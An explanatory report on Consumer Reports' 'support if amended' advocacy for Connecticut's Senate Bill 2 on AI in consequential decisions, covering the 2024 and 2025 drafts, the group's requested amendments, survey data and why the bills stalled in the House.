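# Consumer Reports' qualified support for Connecticut's Senate Bill 2 on artificial intelligence

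## What was Senate Bill 2, and why did Consumer Reports take an interest in it?

Connecticut's Senate Bill 2 (SB 2), "An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence", would have regulated companies that build or use AI for decisions about jobs, housing, credit, health care and similar matters. Its supporters introduced it in the state legislature in 2024 and again in 2025, with the same number and title but different texts, and it failed in the House of Representatives both times. Consumer Reports, a national consumer group, wanted a law of this kind but thought the drafts were too weak.

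Consumer Reports is an independent nonprofit founded in 1936, with about six million members. It is best known for testing and rating products, but it also lobbies. Its advocate on SB 2 was Grace Gedye, a policy analyst. In *Safeguards to Ensure that Artificial Intelligence is a Net Benefit to Consumers*, Gedye and Scherer describe the group's work in the states as testifying, writing letters of support, mobilising members and coordinating with other civil society groups.

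The bill's author was James Maroney, a Democratic state senator who co-chaired the General Law Committee, which handles consumer protection. The bill grew out of a state working group on AI set up in 2023. It included many but not all of the group's consensus recommendations, according to *Committee Approves Amended Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2024), a bulletin from CBIA, Connecticut's main business association.

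Governor Ned Lamont, also a Democrat, was the main obstacle. He threatened to veto the 2024 bill, and his administration was no more supportive of the next one. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2025), a committee summary of the testimony, records that Lamont's economic development commissioner, Daniel O'Keefe, said that the state should strengthen its existing rules, that new anti-discrimination provisions were unnecessary, and that companies might leave Connecticut rather than comply.

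### How the bill worked

The main part of the bill depends on the term "consequential decision", meaning a decision with a serious effect on a person's access to things such as work, housing, credit, education, insurance or health care. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a long list of these decisions, including hiring, firing, pay, promotion, plagiarism detection in schools and short-term lodging. The previous year's first draft, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2024), had a more general list that also included criminal justice. Both call the person affected a "consumer", but the word covers any individual resident of the state, including job applicants and hospital patients.

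A high-risk AI system was one that made a consequential decision or had enough influence on one. The label depended on how the software was used, not how powerful it was, so a program would qualify when ranking job applicants but not when sorting a company's invoices. The first 2024 draft required the software to be a "controlling factor" in the decision but did not define the phrase. The 2025 bill required a "substantial factor", meaning an AI output that alters the outcome of the decision, with an exception for some outputs that a person had helped to produce.

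The harm at issue was algorithmic discrimination, which occurs when using an AI system results in unjustified or unlawful different treatment of people, or a different impact on them, based on a protected trait such as race or sex. For example, an employer's software might mark down women, which is different treatment. It might instead mark down anyone with a gap in their work history, which would have a harsher impact on women if they take more career breaks, even though the same rule applies to everyone.

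Most of the duties fell on developers, which build or sell AI systems, and deployers, which use them on people. The 2025 bill added "integrators", which build someone else's system into their own product. All of them owed a duty of care, meaning they had to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. This is weaker than a ban on causing the harm, because a company that took reasonable steps has met the duty even if its software still discriminates.

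The bill also gave a rebuttable presumption to any company that did the tasks it listed, meaning that a court would assume the company had met its duty to be careful unless the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, proved otherwise. For a developer, the tasks were mostly paperwork for its customers, the deployers. The developer had to tell them what the system was for, what type of data it had learned from, how it had been evaluated, and its known limitations, including any risk of discrimination.

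Deployers had more to do. Each needed a risk management program, which the attorney general would judge against published frameworks such as the one from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. Each also had to complete an impact assessment, a written analysis of the system's purpose, inputs, outputs and discrimination risks, and of the company's steps to address those risks. Companies would mostly have kept these assessments in their own files. The attorney general could demand one during an investigation, but an applicant or tenant generally could not.

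### What a rejected tenant would have received

A case from neighbouring Massachusetts illustrates what consumers stood to gain. Fortune (2024) described a lawsuit involving Mary Louis, a Black woman who applied to rent an apartment there. She received a message that a third-party screening service had "denied your tenancy". She sent references from two landlords showing that she had paid her rent early or on time for 16 years, but was told that the company did not accept appeals and could not override the result.

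If the same thing had happened in Connecticut under the 2025 bill, and the software had counted as high-risk, the landlord would have had to give Louis a pre-decision notice before using it. The notice would have explained in plain language what the system was and what it was for, and given the landlord's contact details. After the rejection, the landlord would have had to tell her the main reasons, how far the software contributed, what type of data it processed and where the data came from. Louis could then have examined her data and corrected mistakes in it.

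Her right to appeal is less certain. The 2025 text allowed an appeal only if the decision was based on inaccurate personal data, with human review "if technically feasible". Good references would not have entitled her to an appeal on their own, because they add favourable evidence without correcting any bad data. The first 2024 draft would have helped her even less, since it required a notice but provided nothing after the decision. Its notice was fuller in one respect, though, because it had to describe any human part in the process and how the automated part fed into the decision.

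The two texts differed in other ways too.

| | First 2024 draft | 2025 bill as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination covered | A materially increased risk of "unjustified" treatment or impact | Actual "unlawful" treatment or impact |
| When a deployer must report discrimination to the attorney general | On finding that it happened or probably happened | On finding that it reached at least 1,000 consumers |
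| Main duties begin | July 1, 2025 | October 1, 2026 |
| Guaranteed right to cure ends | June 30, 2026 | September 30, 2027 |

So by 2025 individuals had gained rights after a decision, while the definition of discrimination had become narrower.

The right to cure in the last row lets a company fix a violation before the state can penalise it. For the first year, the attorney general had to offer companies 60 days to do so where a fix was possible; after that, the offer was optional. Only the attorney general could enforce the bill. Neither text contained a private right of action, which would have let harmed people sue under the bill themselves. The 2025 bill preserved existing claims, so a woman refused credit because of her sex could still have sued under the credit discrimination laws.

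Both bills were also much broader than this. They set rules for generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or sound, and made it a crime to spread fake intimate images. They also included money and planning for workforce training, including a "Connecticut AI Academy". The 2024 draft restricted deceptive AI-made media before elections, and the 2025 bill proposed a supervised program in which companies could test new systems. Consumer Reports addressed almost none of these provisions. Its 2025 requests concerned the part on consequential decisions.

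### Why existing law did not seem enough

Discrimination in hiring, housing and lending was already illegal, whether or not a computer was involved. Consumer Reports' *CR Publishes Artificial Intelligence Policy Recommendations* lists federal credit laws, civil rights laws and state consumer protection laws among those that already protect people from many AI harms. In testimony to the General Law Committee on February 26, 2025, Consumer Reports (2025) accepted that such laws "no doubt apply to AI products" but complained that people would struggle to use them.

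One difficulty is that a person who does not know software scored their application has no reason to suspect it, and without that suspicion a lawyer cannot build a case. Gedye and Matt Scherer, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, argue that a complaint against the video-interview company HireVue came to light only because the applicant had to deal with HireVue's system directly. Applicants do not see a résumé screener at work. Gedye and Scherer add that companies have good reasons to keep their use of these tools secret, since the tools are unpopular, attract regulators and often do not work as intended.

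The other difficulty is that some discrimination claims require proof that somebody meant to treat a person worse because of a protected trait. Gedye warned in testimony that AI systems can "partially stand in for human decision-makers with intent", which makes such cases hard to bring. If a landlord buys a score from a vendor that has never heard of the tenant, it is not obvious whose intent a court should examine.

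This second point is limited because claims based on impact do not require proof of intent. They do require figures on who was accepted and rejected, which a rejected applicant rarely has, so the problem is again secrecy. Secrecy is a better reason for the notices and explanations than for the duty of care. Gedye seems to have weighed them the same way, since the testimony calls the consumer rights "particularly key", while the duty of care was among the things Consumer Reports most wanted to replace.

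O'Keefe's position that the existing rules are enough is hard to reconcile with this unless people have another way to find out that software rejected them. The state's Commission on Human Rights and Opportunities, which enforces Connecticut's anti-discrimination laws, strongly supported the 2025 bill, which also suggests that the existing rules are not enough.

Federal law also left a gap for consumers. The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets Americans correct errors in their credit reports, but it doesn't cover many of the other records a business might rely on, as Consumer Reports' *Majority of Americans are Uncomfortable with AI in Employment, Housing, Healthcare Decisions* (2024) points out. The same article mentions people who sued tenant-screening companies after the software confused them with someone who had a similar name and a criminal record.

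Gedye also had in mind the recent failure of a New York City law that has required employers to disclose certain hiring algorithms since 2023. In February 2024, Gedye published research finding that the law was falling short, and in their later presentation, Gedye and Scherer said companies had "almost totally ignored it". The law applied only to tools that replaced or dominated human judgment, so employers could decide for themselves that theirs did not. Enforcement was also weak. Connecticut's first draft had some of the same features, as it left "controlling factor" undefined and relied on a single enforcer.

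### Four faulty systems

To show that the danger was real, Gedye's testimony cited four cases, all of them from earlier reporting and research:

1. A résumé-screening program settled on two best predictors of job performance: having played lacrosse in high school and being named Jared. The news site Quartz reported this in 2018.
2. A hiring assessment gave high marks for English to someone who had answered entirely in German. Journalists at *MIT Technology Review* found this in 2021 by trying out the product.
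3. A widely used hospital algorithm was meant to pick out the patients who would become sickest, so that they could have extra care. It actually predicted who would cost the most. Less money had gone to Black patients than to equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underrated how ill they were. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published the finding in *Science*.
4. Many hospitals used a program to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It turned out to be only slightly more accurate than flipping a coin.

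All four examples are vivid, and they reappear in Consumer Reports' *Erroneous and Unfair AI Decision Systems* (2025), a position paper from that August. But they are uneven evidence for this bill, because SB 2's duty of care covered only discrimination. Only the hospital algorithm is a documented case of racial bias. The Jared program may well have favoured white men, though the testimony includes no count of who lost out. The other two products simply worked badly, and a sepsis predictor that was equally useless for everybody would not have breached the duty. Its developer would have had to document how it had evaluated the system and what limitations it knew of, which is some help to a hospital but much weaker than a requirement that the system work.

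Consumer Reports wanted AI laws in general to cover more than SB 2 did. In the position paper, it asks for testing for both accuracy and bias, before sale and periodically afterwards. The four old cases show that companies had sold or used defective tools and that it took outsiders to find at least some of the defects, but they can't establish how often tools of this kind go wrong.

### The 2024 survey

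Consumer Reports also had polling on AI from May 2024, when NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, questioned a nationally representative sample of 2,022 US adults by phone and internet. The AI questions were part of a general survey that also asked about passwords, treadmills and eight-track tapes.

Respondents rated how comfortable they would be with several uses of "AI or algorithms". One was a recorded job interview in which the software would grade their answers "and in some cases facial movements". Another was a bank using it "to determine if you qualify for a personal loan", and a third was a landlord or senior community screening them "as a potential tenant". The results from Consumer Reports (2024) were:

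| Scenario | Very uncomfortable | Somewhat uncomfortable | Very or somewhat comfortable | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job interview | 45% | 27% | 17% | 10% |
| Tenant screening | 39% | 30% | 21% | 10% |
| Personal loan | 39% | 27% | 24% | 10% |

Two further scenarios, facial recognition in video surveillance and help with hospital diagnosis and treatment, made 58 to 59% of respondents uncomfortable. Consumer Reports' press release *Many Americans concerned about AI, algorithms* reports that 72% of women and 56% of men were uncomfortable with the hospital scenario. Those two figures average well above the overall total, so they presumably exclude people who were unsure.

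The survey then asked people to imagine that a program had determined whether they got a job interview. Of those asked, 83% said they would want to know specifically what information about them the program had used, 10% preferred not to know and 7% did not care. If some of that information was wrong, 91% would want the chance to correct it.

These last two answers correspond closely to rights in the 2025 bill, and they are lopsided enough that small changes in wording would probably not reverse them. But respondents did not have to weigh a right to correct data against higher costs or slower decisions, and the discomfort questions did not cover human landlords or loan officers making the same judgments. The sample was national, and no question mentioned SB 2. The survey is decent evidence that the public disliked these uses of AI and wanted some recourse, but much weaker evidence about how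 a law should provide it. It also came too late for the first attempt, the 2024 bill, which the Connecticut Senate had already passed that April.

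## What did Consumer Reports ask for in 2024, and how did the bill fail?

Consumer Reports submitted written testimony before the General Law Committee's February 29 public hearing on the 2024 bill. In its summary, Consumer Reports commended lawmakers for taking on the issue but urged them to strengthen the bill. It wanted a tighter definition of "automated decision tools", useful explanations for the people affected, a broader duty of care on developers, and a right for consumers to sue.

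### The February requests

Consumer Reports feared that businesses would use the definition of "automated decision tool" to evade the law. Its summary doesn't identify the words it objected to, but the Connecticut General Assembly's first draft had two obvious weak points. The draft didn't define "controlling factor", and it counted a tool only if a company had "specifically developed and marketed" it, or specifically modified it, for consequential decisions.

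If an employer had pasted résumés into a general-purpose chatbot and relied on its ranking, the chatbot would have been a high-risk AI system, because that label depended on use. But the draft defined algorithmic discrimination as a risk created by an automated decision tool, and the chatbot would not have been one because nobody had built or sold it for hiring. If it marked down women, the result would not have counted as algorithmic discrimination.

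The draft did not require an explanation after a decision. Consumer Reports asked for one detailed enough for people to tell whether the decision relied on inaccurate information "or inferences" about them. A screening program might have a tenant's correct income and address but wrongly predict that the tenant will leave within months, and the tenant couldn't find that error by checking only the raw data.

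The duty of care on developers of high-risk systems covered only discrimination. The same draft put a much wider duty on developers of generative AI. They had to take reasonable care against deceptive trade practices, invasions of privacy, breaches of intellectual property rights, and any emotional, financial, mental, physical or reputational injury for which state law already offered a remedy. Consumer Reports wanted the wider duty for both groups. (In 2025 it would ask for an outright ban on discrimination instead.)

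The split was hard to defend because the maker of an image generator had to guard against more kinds of harm than the maker of hospital software. Under the wider duty, the developer of the faulty sepsis predictor might have been in breach if patients foreseeably came to harm, regardless of their race.

The request for a private right of action needed little new drafting, though it sounds like the most radical of the requests. The draft classed a violation as an unfair trade practice, and Connecticut's Unfair Trade Practices Act normally lets consumers sue over those. But the draft excluded the section of the Act that gives them this right, so Consumer Reports was in effect asking lawmakers to delete that exclusion. Without proper explanations, though, few people would have known enough to use the right.

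### How the text changed before the vote

Legislators rewrote the bill three times in six weeks. According to the Connecticut General Assembly, the General Law Committee approved a substitute version 22 to 0 on March 12. The Senate amended it on April 17 and sent it to the Judiciary Committee, which approved it 29 to 6 on April 22. Two days later the Senate amended it again and passed it.

The table compares the February draft and the March substitute with the version that passed, as described in CBIA's *Senate Approves Sweeping AI Legislation* (2024) and in Consumer Reports' press release on the vote.

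| | February draft | March committee version | Version the Senate passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's role in the decision | "Controlling factor" | "Controlling factor" | "Substantial factor" |
| Reasons after a rejection | None | None | Main reason, AI's contribution, data used and its source |
| Correction and appeal | Neither | Neither | Both, with human review if technically feasible |
| What deployers could withhold | Trade secrets | Trade secrets and other "confidential or proprietary" information | "Confidential and proprietary" information |
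| Enforcers | Attorney general | Attorney general, consumer protection department, human rights commission | Attorney general |
| Small deployers | Covered | Covered | Exempt if they had under 50 employees and did not train the system on their own data |

The final version of the bill required much of what Consumer Reports had asked for on explanations, though the right to correct "incorrect personal data" might not have covered wrong inferences about a person drawn from accurate data.

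In the March text, the Connecticut General Assembly dropped the term "automated decision tool" but moved the words "specifically developed and marketed" into the definition of a high-risk AI system. An employer using a general-purpose chatbot would then have been exempt from the high-risk duties. The version the Senate passed closed this gap by covering any AI system that was a substantial factor in a decision when deployed.

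The committee did the reverse of what Consumer Reports wanted on the duty of care. It replaced the broad duty on generative AI developers with the narrow one, which was limited to discrimination. The two groups now had the same duty, but consumers had lost protection.

The March version of the bill made enforcement much stronger by letting people complain to the Commission on Human Rights and Opportunities, which could treat a deployer's failure to take reasonable care as a discriminatory practice. This was the closest the 2024 bill came to the right to sue that Consumer Reports had requested. The provision lasted about five weeks before it was removed on April 17. The business group CBIA called it a "back-door private right of action" in *Senate Refers Amended AI Bill to Judiciary Committee* (2024) and welcomed its removal.

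Other cuts received less attention. The February draft covered decisions about any "essential good or service". The April 17 amendment narrowed this to essential utilities, such as electricity, heat and internet access, and the final version dropped those too. Companies would no longer have to tell the attorney general when their software had probably discriminated, only when they found that it had.

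The exemption for small deployers could have been the largest cut. A landlord who had a few employees and bought a standard tenant-screening product would have owed a rejected tenant nothing. CBIA thought the exemption was too narrow because it expected that employers would have to tune hiring software with their own data, which would disqualify them. The bill did not define "training", so it could be read to include or exclude such tuning.

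### A "landmark" bill with four faults

When the Senate passed the bill, Consumer Reports welcomed it but asked for improvements. Its release, *Connecticut's landmark Artificial Intelligence bill clears the Senate*, noted that Connecticut would be the first state with a comprehensive AI law. Gedye thanked Maroney and the legislature, and said it was "critical to get it right" because no state yet had a broad law on AI bias. The release then listed four faults in the bill.

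Consumer Reports wanted lawmakers to "restore" a requirement that companies tell people, before using AI on them, which personal information the tool considers and why it is relevant. Both the February and March texts required a notice, but neither required it to include those two items, so Consumer Reports was asking for more than either text had offered. CBIA's summary of the final version still mentions telling consumers that a high-risk system is involved, so the Senate seems to have cut the notice's contents but kept some form of notice.

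**Independent impact assessments.** Consumer Reports objected to companies assessing their own products and wanted independent third parties to do it. This request was new, since both earlier texts let a deployer do the assessment itself or hire someone else. The objection is reasonable, because a company that finds discrimination in its own system creates evidence against itself. But an outside assessor whom the company chooses and pays also has a reason to please it, so much would have depended on how the law defined "independent".

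The bill's limits on what companies could keep confidential clearly weakened between February and March. In February, a deployer could withhold only trade secrets, which state law defines. From March, it could also withhold "other confidential or proprietary information", which the bill left undefined. Consumer Reports warned that companies could use this to hide ordinary business information, "rendering the disclosure requirements useless". That fairly described the risk to consumers, because the exception applied to the notices they would receive. In the March text, it did not apply to the attorney general, who could still demand a company's records during an investigation.

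Consumer Reports argued against leaving enforcement to the attorney general alone, because attorneys general have too many laws to enforce and too few staff. It said companies might then decide that the risk of a penalty was low enough to ignore the law. The Connecticut Office of Fiscal Analysis' *OFA Fiscal Note* (2024) estimated that the March version would cost the attorney general's office $480,000 in the first fiscal year and $640,000 in the second. That would pay for a small team to oversee employers, landlords, lenders, insurers and hospitals across the state, and the estimate assumed that other agencies would share the work.

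The bill also made cases harder to win. Besides the rebuttable presumption and the right to cure, the February and March texts gave a full defence to companies that followed a recognised risk framework, found a violation through their own checks or user feedback, and fixed it within 60 days. The defence rewarded companies for looking for problems, but a small enforcement team would have had to spend time on cases that companies could still defeat.

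In its April release, Consumer Reports asked for stronger enforcement but did not mention a private right of action or repeat its request for a broader duty of care. Press releases are short, so these omissions are weak evidence that it had given up on either.

### Why the House never voted

The Senate vote was 24 to 12, with every Democrat in favour and every Republican against. Two Republican senators, John Kissel and Stephen Harding, had voted for the bill in the Judiciary Committee on April 22, according to Connecticut General Assembly records. Legislators sometimes vote for a bill in committee just to keep it moving, and both men spoke against it two days later. Kissel warned of a "nanny state", and Harding of unintended consequences.

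The greater difficulty was among Democrats. Connecticut Public's *Senate Democrats pass AI bill over Lamont's objections* reports that House Speaker Matt Ritter had warned Maroney the week before that he was unlikely to call a vote unless Maroney addressed the Lamont administration's concerns about the first seven sections. Those sections contained the rules for developers and deployers, including everything Consumer Reports wanted to strengthen, so Maroney was under pressure to weaken the same provisions. He narrowed the bill and offered a compromise, but neither satisfied the governor.

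Businesses were divided over the bill. The Consumer Technology Association, a trade group with more than 1,000 member companies, opposed it. Microsoft and IBM supported it, and Google moved from opposition to neutrality. Microsoft and IBM's support is consistent with Consumer Reports' view that the requirements were "basic", although large companies can also afford compliance costs that would hurt smaller rivals.

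Lamont told the news site CT Insider that he was "not convinced that you want 50 states each doing their own thing", or that Connecticut should go first, as quoted in *Connecticut swings big on AI regulation—and strikes out* (Lazzaro, 2024). He preferred to work with other governors. He worried that AI startups would go to Georgia or Texas. He also thought the bill was moving too fast, and favoured a smaller one against election deepfakes and AI-made pornography.

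The worry about startups is weaker than it looks, because the bill applied to anyone "doing business in this state". A company that moved to Texas and kept selling to Connecticut employers would still have had to comply. The Consumer Technology Association complained that the obligations "would reach far beyond Connecticut". A startup might still have avoided the state to be safe, or because it saw the law as a bad sign.

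Lamont had a better case that the bill was moving too fast. Senators rewrote important definitions on April 17 and again on April 24, two weeks before the session ended. The objection to going first was reasonable in April, but not for long. Maroney had developed the rules with a bipartisan group of legislators from other states, and Colorado enacted a similar law that same year. But Connecticut's neighbours had nothing comparable, and CBIA reported that business and economic development leaders wanted the rules to take effect only once enough surrounding states had adopted them.

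After the Senate vote, Ritter indicated that he might call the bill for a vote unless the administration explicitly threatened a veto: "They're gonna have to say, 'We would veto the bill.'" Lamont told reporters in early May that he would veto it. Bloomberg Government's *AI Bill Targeting Private Sector Stalls in Connecticut House* (2024) reports that Maroney conceded on May 7 that the bill would not advance. The session ended at midnight on May 8 without a House vote. According to Newsday (2024), Maroney told reporters it was "disappointing Connecticut is losing its chance to lead in the AI space" but expected something to pass the next year.

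CBIA's *Sweeping Artificial Intelligence Bill Stalls in House* (2024) lists "consumer advocates" among those with concerns about the first seven sections, alongside industry and Governor Lamont. Consumer Reports was concerned only that those sections were too weak. Concessions to the other side had weakened the bill's consumer protections considerably without winning over Lamont. Consumer Reports' own amendments would not have helped with him either, since he objected to any state acting alone and was unlikely to prefer a stricter bill.

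### After the bill died

No Consumer Reports statement on the bill's failure has been found, but that doesn't show how the group viewed it. Its September 2024 tracker of state AI bills, *An Emergent Focus on Discrimination in Automated Decision Systems* (Rubenstein, 2024), includes SB 2 in a table, but the discussion of bias bills concentrates on the two that became law, in Colorado and Illinois.

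Rubenstein also found that task forces created by new state laws that year had 129 seats, including 22 for industry and only two for consumers. SB 2's first draft similarly reserved four seats on a new AI advisory council for industry and none for consumer groups. Consumer Reports didn't mention this in either of its 2024 lists for Connecticut.

Consumer Reports (2024) took its requests to New York that September, calling in testimony for clear disclosure whenever an algorithm helps make a consequential decision. It could by then cite its national survey. It also signed a joint statement, published by the ACLU of Connecticut for the 2025 session, that credited Connecticut with "a crucial role in kickstarting the national conversation about managing AI risks" in 2024.

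## What did Consumer Reports want changed in 2025, and how strong were its arguments?

At the February 2025 hearing, Consumer Reports gave the General Law Committee testimony marked "Support if Amended". It praised the new bill's aims and the rights it gave consumers, but complained of "loopholes, exemptions, and shields" that would let companies avoid the rules. The group had been in touch with Maroney several times over the previous fall and winter.

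Suppose, for example, that Dana applies for an office job in Hartford, and the employer's software scores every résumé from 0 to 100. It penalizes career gaps and gives her 38 because she once took four years off to raise her children. A recruiter glances at the score and the résumé and rejects her. Suppose also that the penalty is so heavy that its effect on women is unlawful.

### Would the law have covered the software?

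The bill exempted any system intended to perform a "narrow procedural task" or to detect "decision-making patterns" without defining either phrase. Consumer Reports feared that employers would call résumé scoring a narrow procedural task, and asked lawmakers to cut both exemptions. It also said the procedural-task exemption was unnecessary because the bill separately exempted spellcheckers, spreadsheets and databases.

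The bill's text supports this argument. A spreadsheet lost its exemption if it was a substantial factor in a consequential decision, but software performing a "narrow procedural task" kept its exemption even then. The testimony left out one safeguard, which denied this exemption to software meant to replace or influence, without enough human review, an assessment "previously completed by an individual." That phrase most naturally means a judgment somebody has already made. Nobody had assessed Dana before the software did, so on that reading the safeguard would not have helped her.

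The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025), a nonprofit in Washington, thought the exemptions came from the European Union's AI Act, and objected that Connecticut lacked the strong privacy law that supports the European version. EPIC also cited a study of New York City's hiring algorithm law, which found that fewer than 20 of 391 employers had posted the required audit reports or notices. Some of the others may not have used hiring algorithms, but outsiders could not tell which. Dana's employer could also have decided that Connecticut's law did not cover it and told her nothing.

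Even without the exemptions, the software had to be a "substantial factor", which the bill defined as an AI output that "alters the outcome" of a decision. The attorney general might have had to show that the recruiter would have chosen Dana without the score, and Consumer Reports pointed out that even the recruiter might not know this. Dana's score would easily meet the test in Colorado's 2024 law, which Consumer Reports proposed instead. Under that test, the output only has to assist in making the decision and be "capable of altering" the outcome.

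This is one of the group's best arguments, but the group overlooked a clause that weakens it. The definition also included any AI output "used as a basis" for a decision, so the attorney general could have relied on the recruiter's use of the score without proving what would have happened without it. EPIC noticed the clause and asked lawmakers to add "in whole or in part", so that companies could not argue that a score was only part of the basis.

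The definition also excluded an output if a person had taken part in the data processing, had "meaningfully considered" the data and could change the result. Consumer Reports wanted to remove this exclusion, citing research that people tend to defer to automated systems even when they suspect something is wrong. A recruiter who rubber-stamped Dana's score would not have meaningfully considered the data, so the exclusion should not have applied. But the attorney general would have had to find out how much thought the recruiter gave the data.

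Businesses wanted a narrower test. Workday, which sells human resources software, said the definition would cover low-risk tools, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's summary of the testimony. The Consumer Technology Association (2025) asked for the words "principal basis", which would let Dana's employer say the score was one consideration among several. CBIA's *Lawmakers Review Sweeping AI Bill* warned that résumé parsing, applicant screening and even interview scheduling would each require an impact assessment.

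CBIA overstated the burden, since the bill let one assessment cover "a comparable set" of systems and a scheduling program rarely affects who gets the job. But CBIA was right that the rules could apply to ordinary software. A résumé parser that misreads a date could keep someone from being hired, and the Colorado wording would cover it. Connecticut chose nearly the same wording for the employment rules in its 2026 law, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

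### A ban or a duty of care?

Even if the attorney general got past the definitions and proved that the software discriminated against women, the employer could still win. The employer owed only reasonable care, and a court would presume that it had taken such care if it had a risk management program, completed its impact assessments and sent its notices. The attorney general would then need evidence to the contrary, such as an email showing that a manager had ignored a warning about career gaps.

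Consumer Reports supported the aim of these provisions but feared that their wording would damage existing civil rights law. It made three objections:

1. A duty of care implies that discrimination by software is less serious than other discrimination, which the law simply prohibits.
2. A company could comply with the new law while breaking employment discrimination law, which would complicate cases and confuse juries.
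3. Court decisions under the weaker standard could "bleed into" how judges read the older laws.

Consumer Reports asked for an outright ban on using AI in a way that causes discrimination and on selling products that discriminate. Failing that, it wanted lawmakers to keep the duty of care and drop the presumption. In 2024 it had instead asked for a broader duty of care on developers. The ban would have been stricter than that duty but covered fewer kinds of harm.

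The first objection is sound. The other two are weaker than they look, because a clause in the enforcement section of the Connecticut General Assembly's text limited the presumption to cases the attorney general brought under the bill and preserved every other legal claim. Dana could have sued under employment discrimination law, and her employer could not have used the presumption against her. The Connecticut Trial Lawyers Association called this clause "essential". Judges might still have come to assume that a careful company does not discriminate, but Consumer Reports gave no example of that happening elsewhere.

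The group also described the tasks that earned the presumption as "largely procedural". That description fit developers better than deployers. A deployer had to review its system each year to ensure that it was not causing discrimination, and developers had no equivalent duty. An employer that never checked how many women it rejected would therefore have had trouble claiming the presumption.

The bill counted only "unlawful" treatment as algorithmic discrimination, so an employer that broke the ban would usually have broken another law too. The ban would have mattered more for developers, because one vendor can sell the same faulty product to hundreds of employers. But a vendor doesn't control how customers use the product, and Workday told the committee that developers often cannot see customers' data after a sale. Workday supported both the duty of care and the presumption.

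Consumer Reports' fallback deals with this problem better than the ban does. Without the presumption, a vendor that could not have foreseen the harm would still be protected, but one that completed its paperwork and skipped a cheap test might not be. The group expected such tests to become simpler and cheaper, which would raise the standard of reasonable care. Companies would be less certain about what the law required, which is probably why Workday liked the presumption.

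### What would Dana have learned, and could she have appealed?

The bill already required a notice before the decision, but Dana's could have been vague. Consumer Reports wanted the notice to list the personal characteristics that the software measured, how it measured them, and why they were relevant to the job. It also wanted the notice to describe any human role in the process and how the automated part informed the decision, which the first 2024 draft had required. Dana might then have learned that the software counted career gaps in time to explain hers to the recruiter.

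The American Staffing Association said that agencies could not notify everyone whose résumé they screened, and asked that a website pop-up count as notice. A pop-up seems reasonable for people who apply through the site, but it would miss anyone whose résumé the agency found elsewhere. Chamber of Progress, a tech industry group, feared that notices would reveal sensitive business information. The bill let companies withhold trade secrets if they told the consumer they were doing so and why. It no longer had the vaguer exception for "confidential or proprietary" information that Consumer Reports had attacked in 2024.

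A company could also refuse an appeal that was "not in the best interest of the consumer". Consumer Reports argued that consumers can judge this for themselves and need not appeal if they don't want to. It asked lawmakers to cut the exception or limit it to cases where delay might endanger someone's life or safety. Its argument is hard to rebut, especially since danger from delay was the bill's only example of when the exception would apply.

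But the change would not have helped Dana. The bill let people appeal only decisions based on inaccurate data, and her career gap was real. EPIC asked lawmakers to remove that restriction so that people could appeal any decision they thought wrong or unfair. Consumer Reports did not ask for this, although the restriction would probably have blocked far more appeals than the "best interest" exception.

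### Which organisations would have been exempt?

Consumer Reports questioned three exemptions, most convincingly the one for insurers. The bill treated an insurer as fully compliant if it kept a written AI program that met the Insurance Commissioner's requirements. Banks could get similar treatment only if their regulators' rules were at least as strict as the bill, but insurers faced no such condition. Consumer Reports proposed applying the law to insurers until the commissioner adopted substantially similar rules. Insurance trade groups told the committee that their industry was already heavily regulated and that Connecticut had recently issued a bulletin on insurers' use of AI.

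Consumer Reports was less accurate about HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. It objected to exempting companies that HIPAA covers, but the exemption applied only to AI recommendations that a health care provider had to act on and that were "not considered to be high risk". The bill's main duties applied only to high-risk systems, so the exemption relieved companies of very little. Hospitals did not think it protected them. CT Mirror (2025) reported that Trinity Health of New England, which owns St. Francis Hospital in Hartford and five others, said the bill reached "practically every use of AI in healthcare" and asked for a full exemption.

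Consumer Reports also saw no reason to exempt AI systems that federal agencies acquire. It did not mention that the exemption did not cover high-risk systems used for employment or housing decisions. Its objection still applied to systems used for decisions about credit, health care and government services.

### Who would have enforced the law?

Consumer Reports wanted to remove the right to cure. It argued that attorneys general can already drop a case when the facts no longer justify it, and that a guaranteed chance to fix violations gives companies a reason not to fix them until they are caught. In Dana's case, the employer could have repaired the software within 60 days and avoided a penalty, but she still wouldn't have the job.

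The Consumer Technology Association wanted a longer cure period. EPIC accepted the guaranteed first year as "a reasonable compromise" but wanted to abolish the optional cures that followed. Neither position is clearly right. The main duties did not begin until a year after the law took effect, so companies would already have had time to prepare. Optional cures gave the attorney general little that the office did not already have, so by Consumer Reports' own reasoning they were fairly harmless.

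Consumer Reports repeated its 2024 request for a private right of action and its complaint about relying on one busy office. It added that at least three other states were considering similar bills with a right to sue. The Consumer Technology Association preferred to leave enforcement to the attorney general so that companies could focus on "innovation rather than fighting lawsuits".

Since the bill preserved existing discrimination claims, the right to sue would have mattered most for the new duties. Dana could have sued an employer that never sent her a notice, a violation that a small state office is likely to miss. But lawyers could also have brought many cases over minor paperwork defects, and Consumer Reports did not suggest any limit, such as capped damages, that might have reduced that risk.

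### Did Connecticut need the law at all?

Some opponents rejected the regulatory part of the bill. O'Keefe, the governor's economic development commissioner, warned in his testimony of a "chilling effect" and said, "We're too early here." He argued that Connecticut, with only 1% of the country's population, should not be the first state in its region to act. According to the committee's summary, he also described the economic damage done by past attempts to ban technologies.

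Those examples were a poor comparison, because the sections he opposed did not ban any technology. The regional argument was better, since a company might decide that a small market is not worth the extra compliance work. Colorado had passed a similar law, but its governor was already seeking changes to it. Roland Lemar, the committee's other chair, told O'Keefe that some academic research favours regulating early, before an industry becomes entrenched, and O'Keefe did not reply.

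R Street, a free-market think tank, preferred existing laws to new rules, as O'Keefe did. It wanted to give developers "the widest latitude possible" and hold them accountable if they broke existing laws. Attorney General William Tong later advised businesses on how those laws applied to AI, according to Freshfields' *Connecticut Poised to Enact One of the Nation's Most Comprehensive AI Laws* (2026). But Dana can't hold anyone accountable under those laws if she doesn't know that software scored her.

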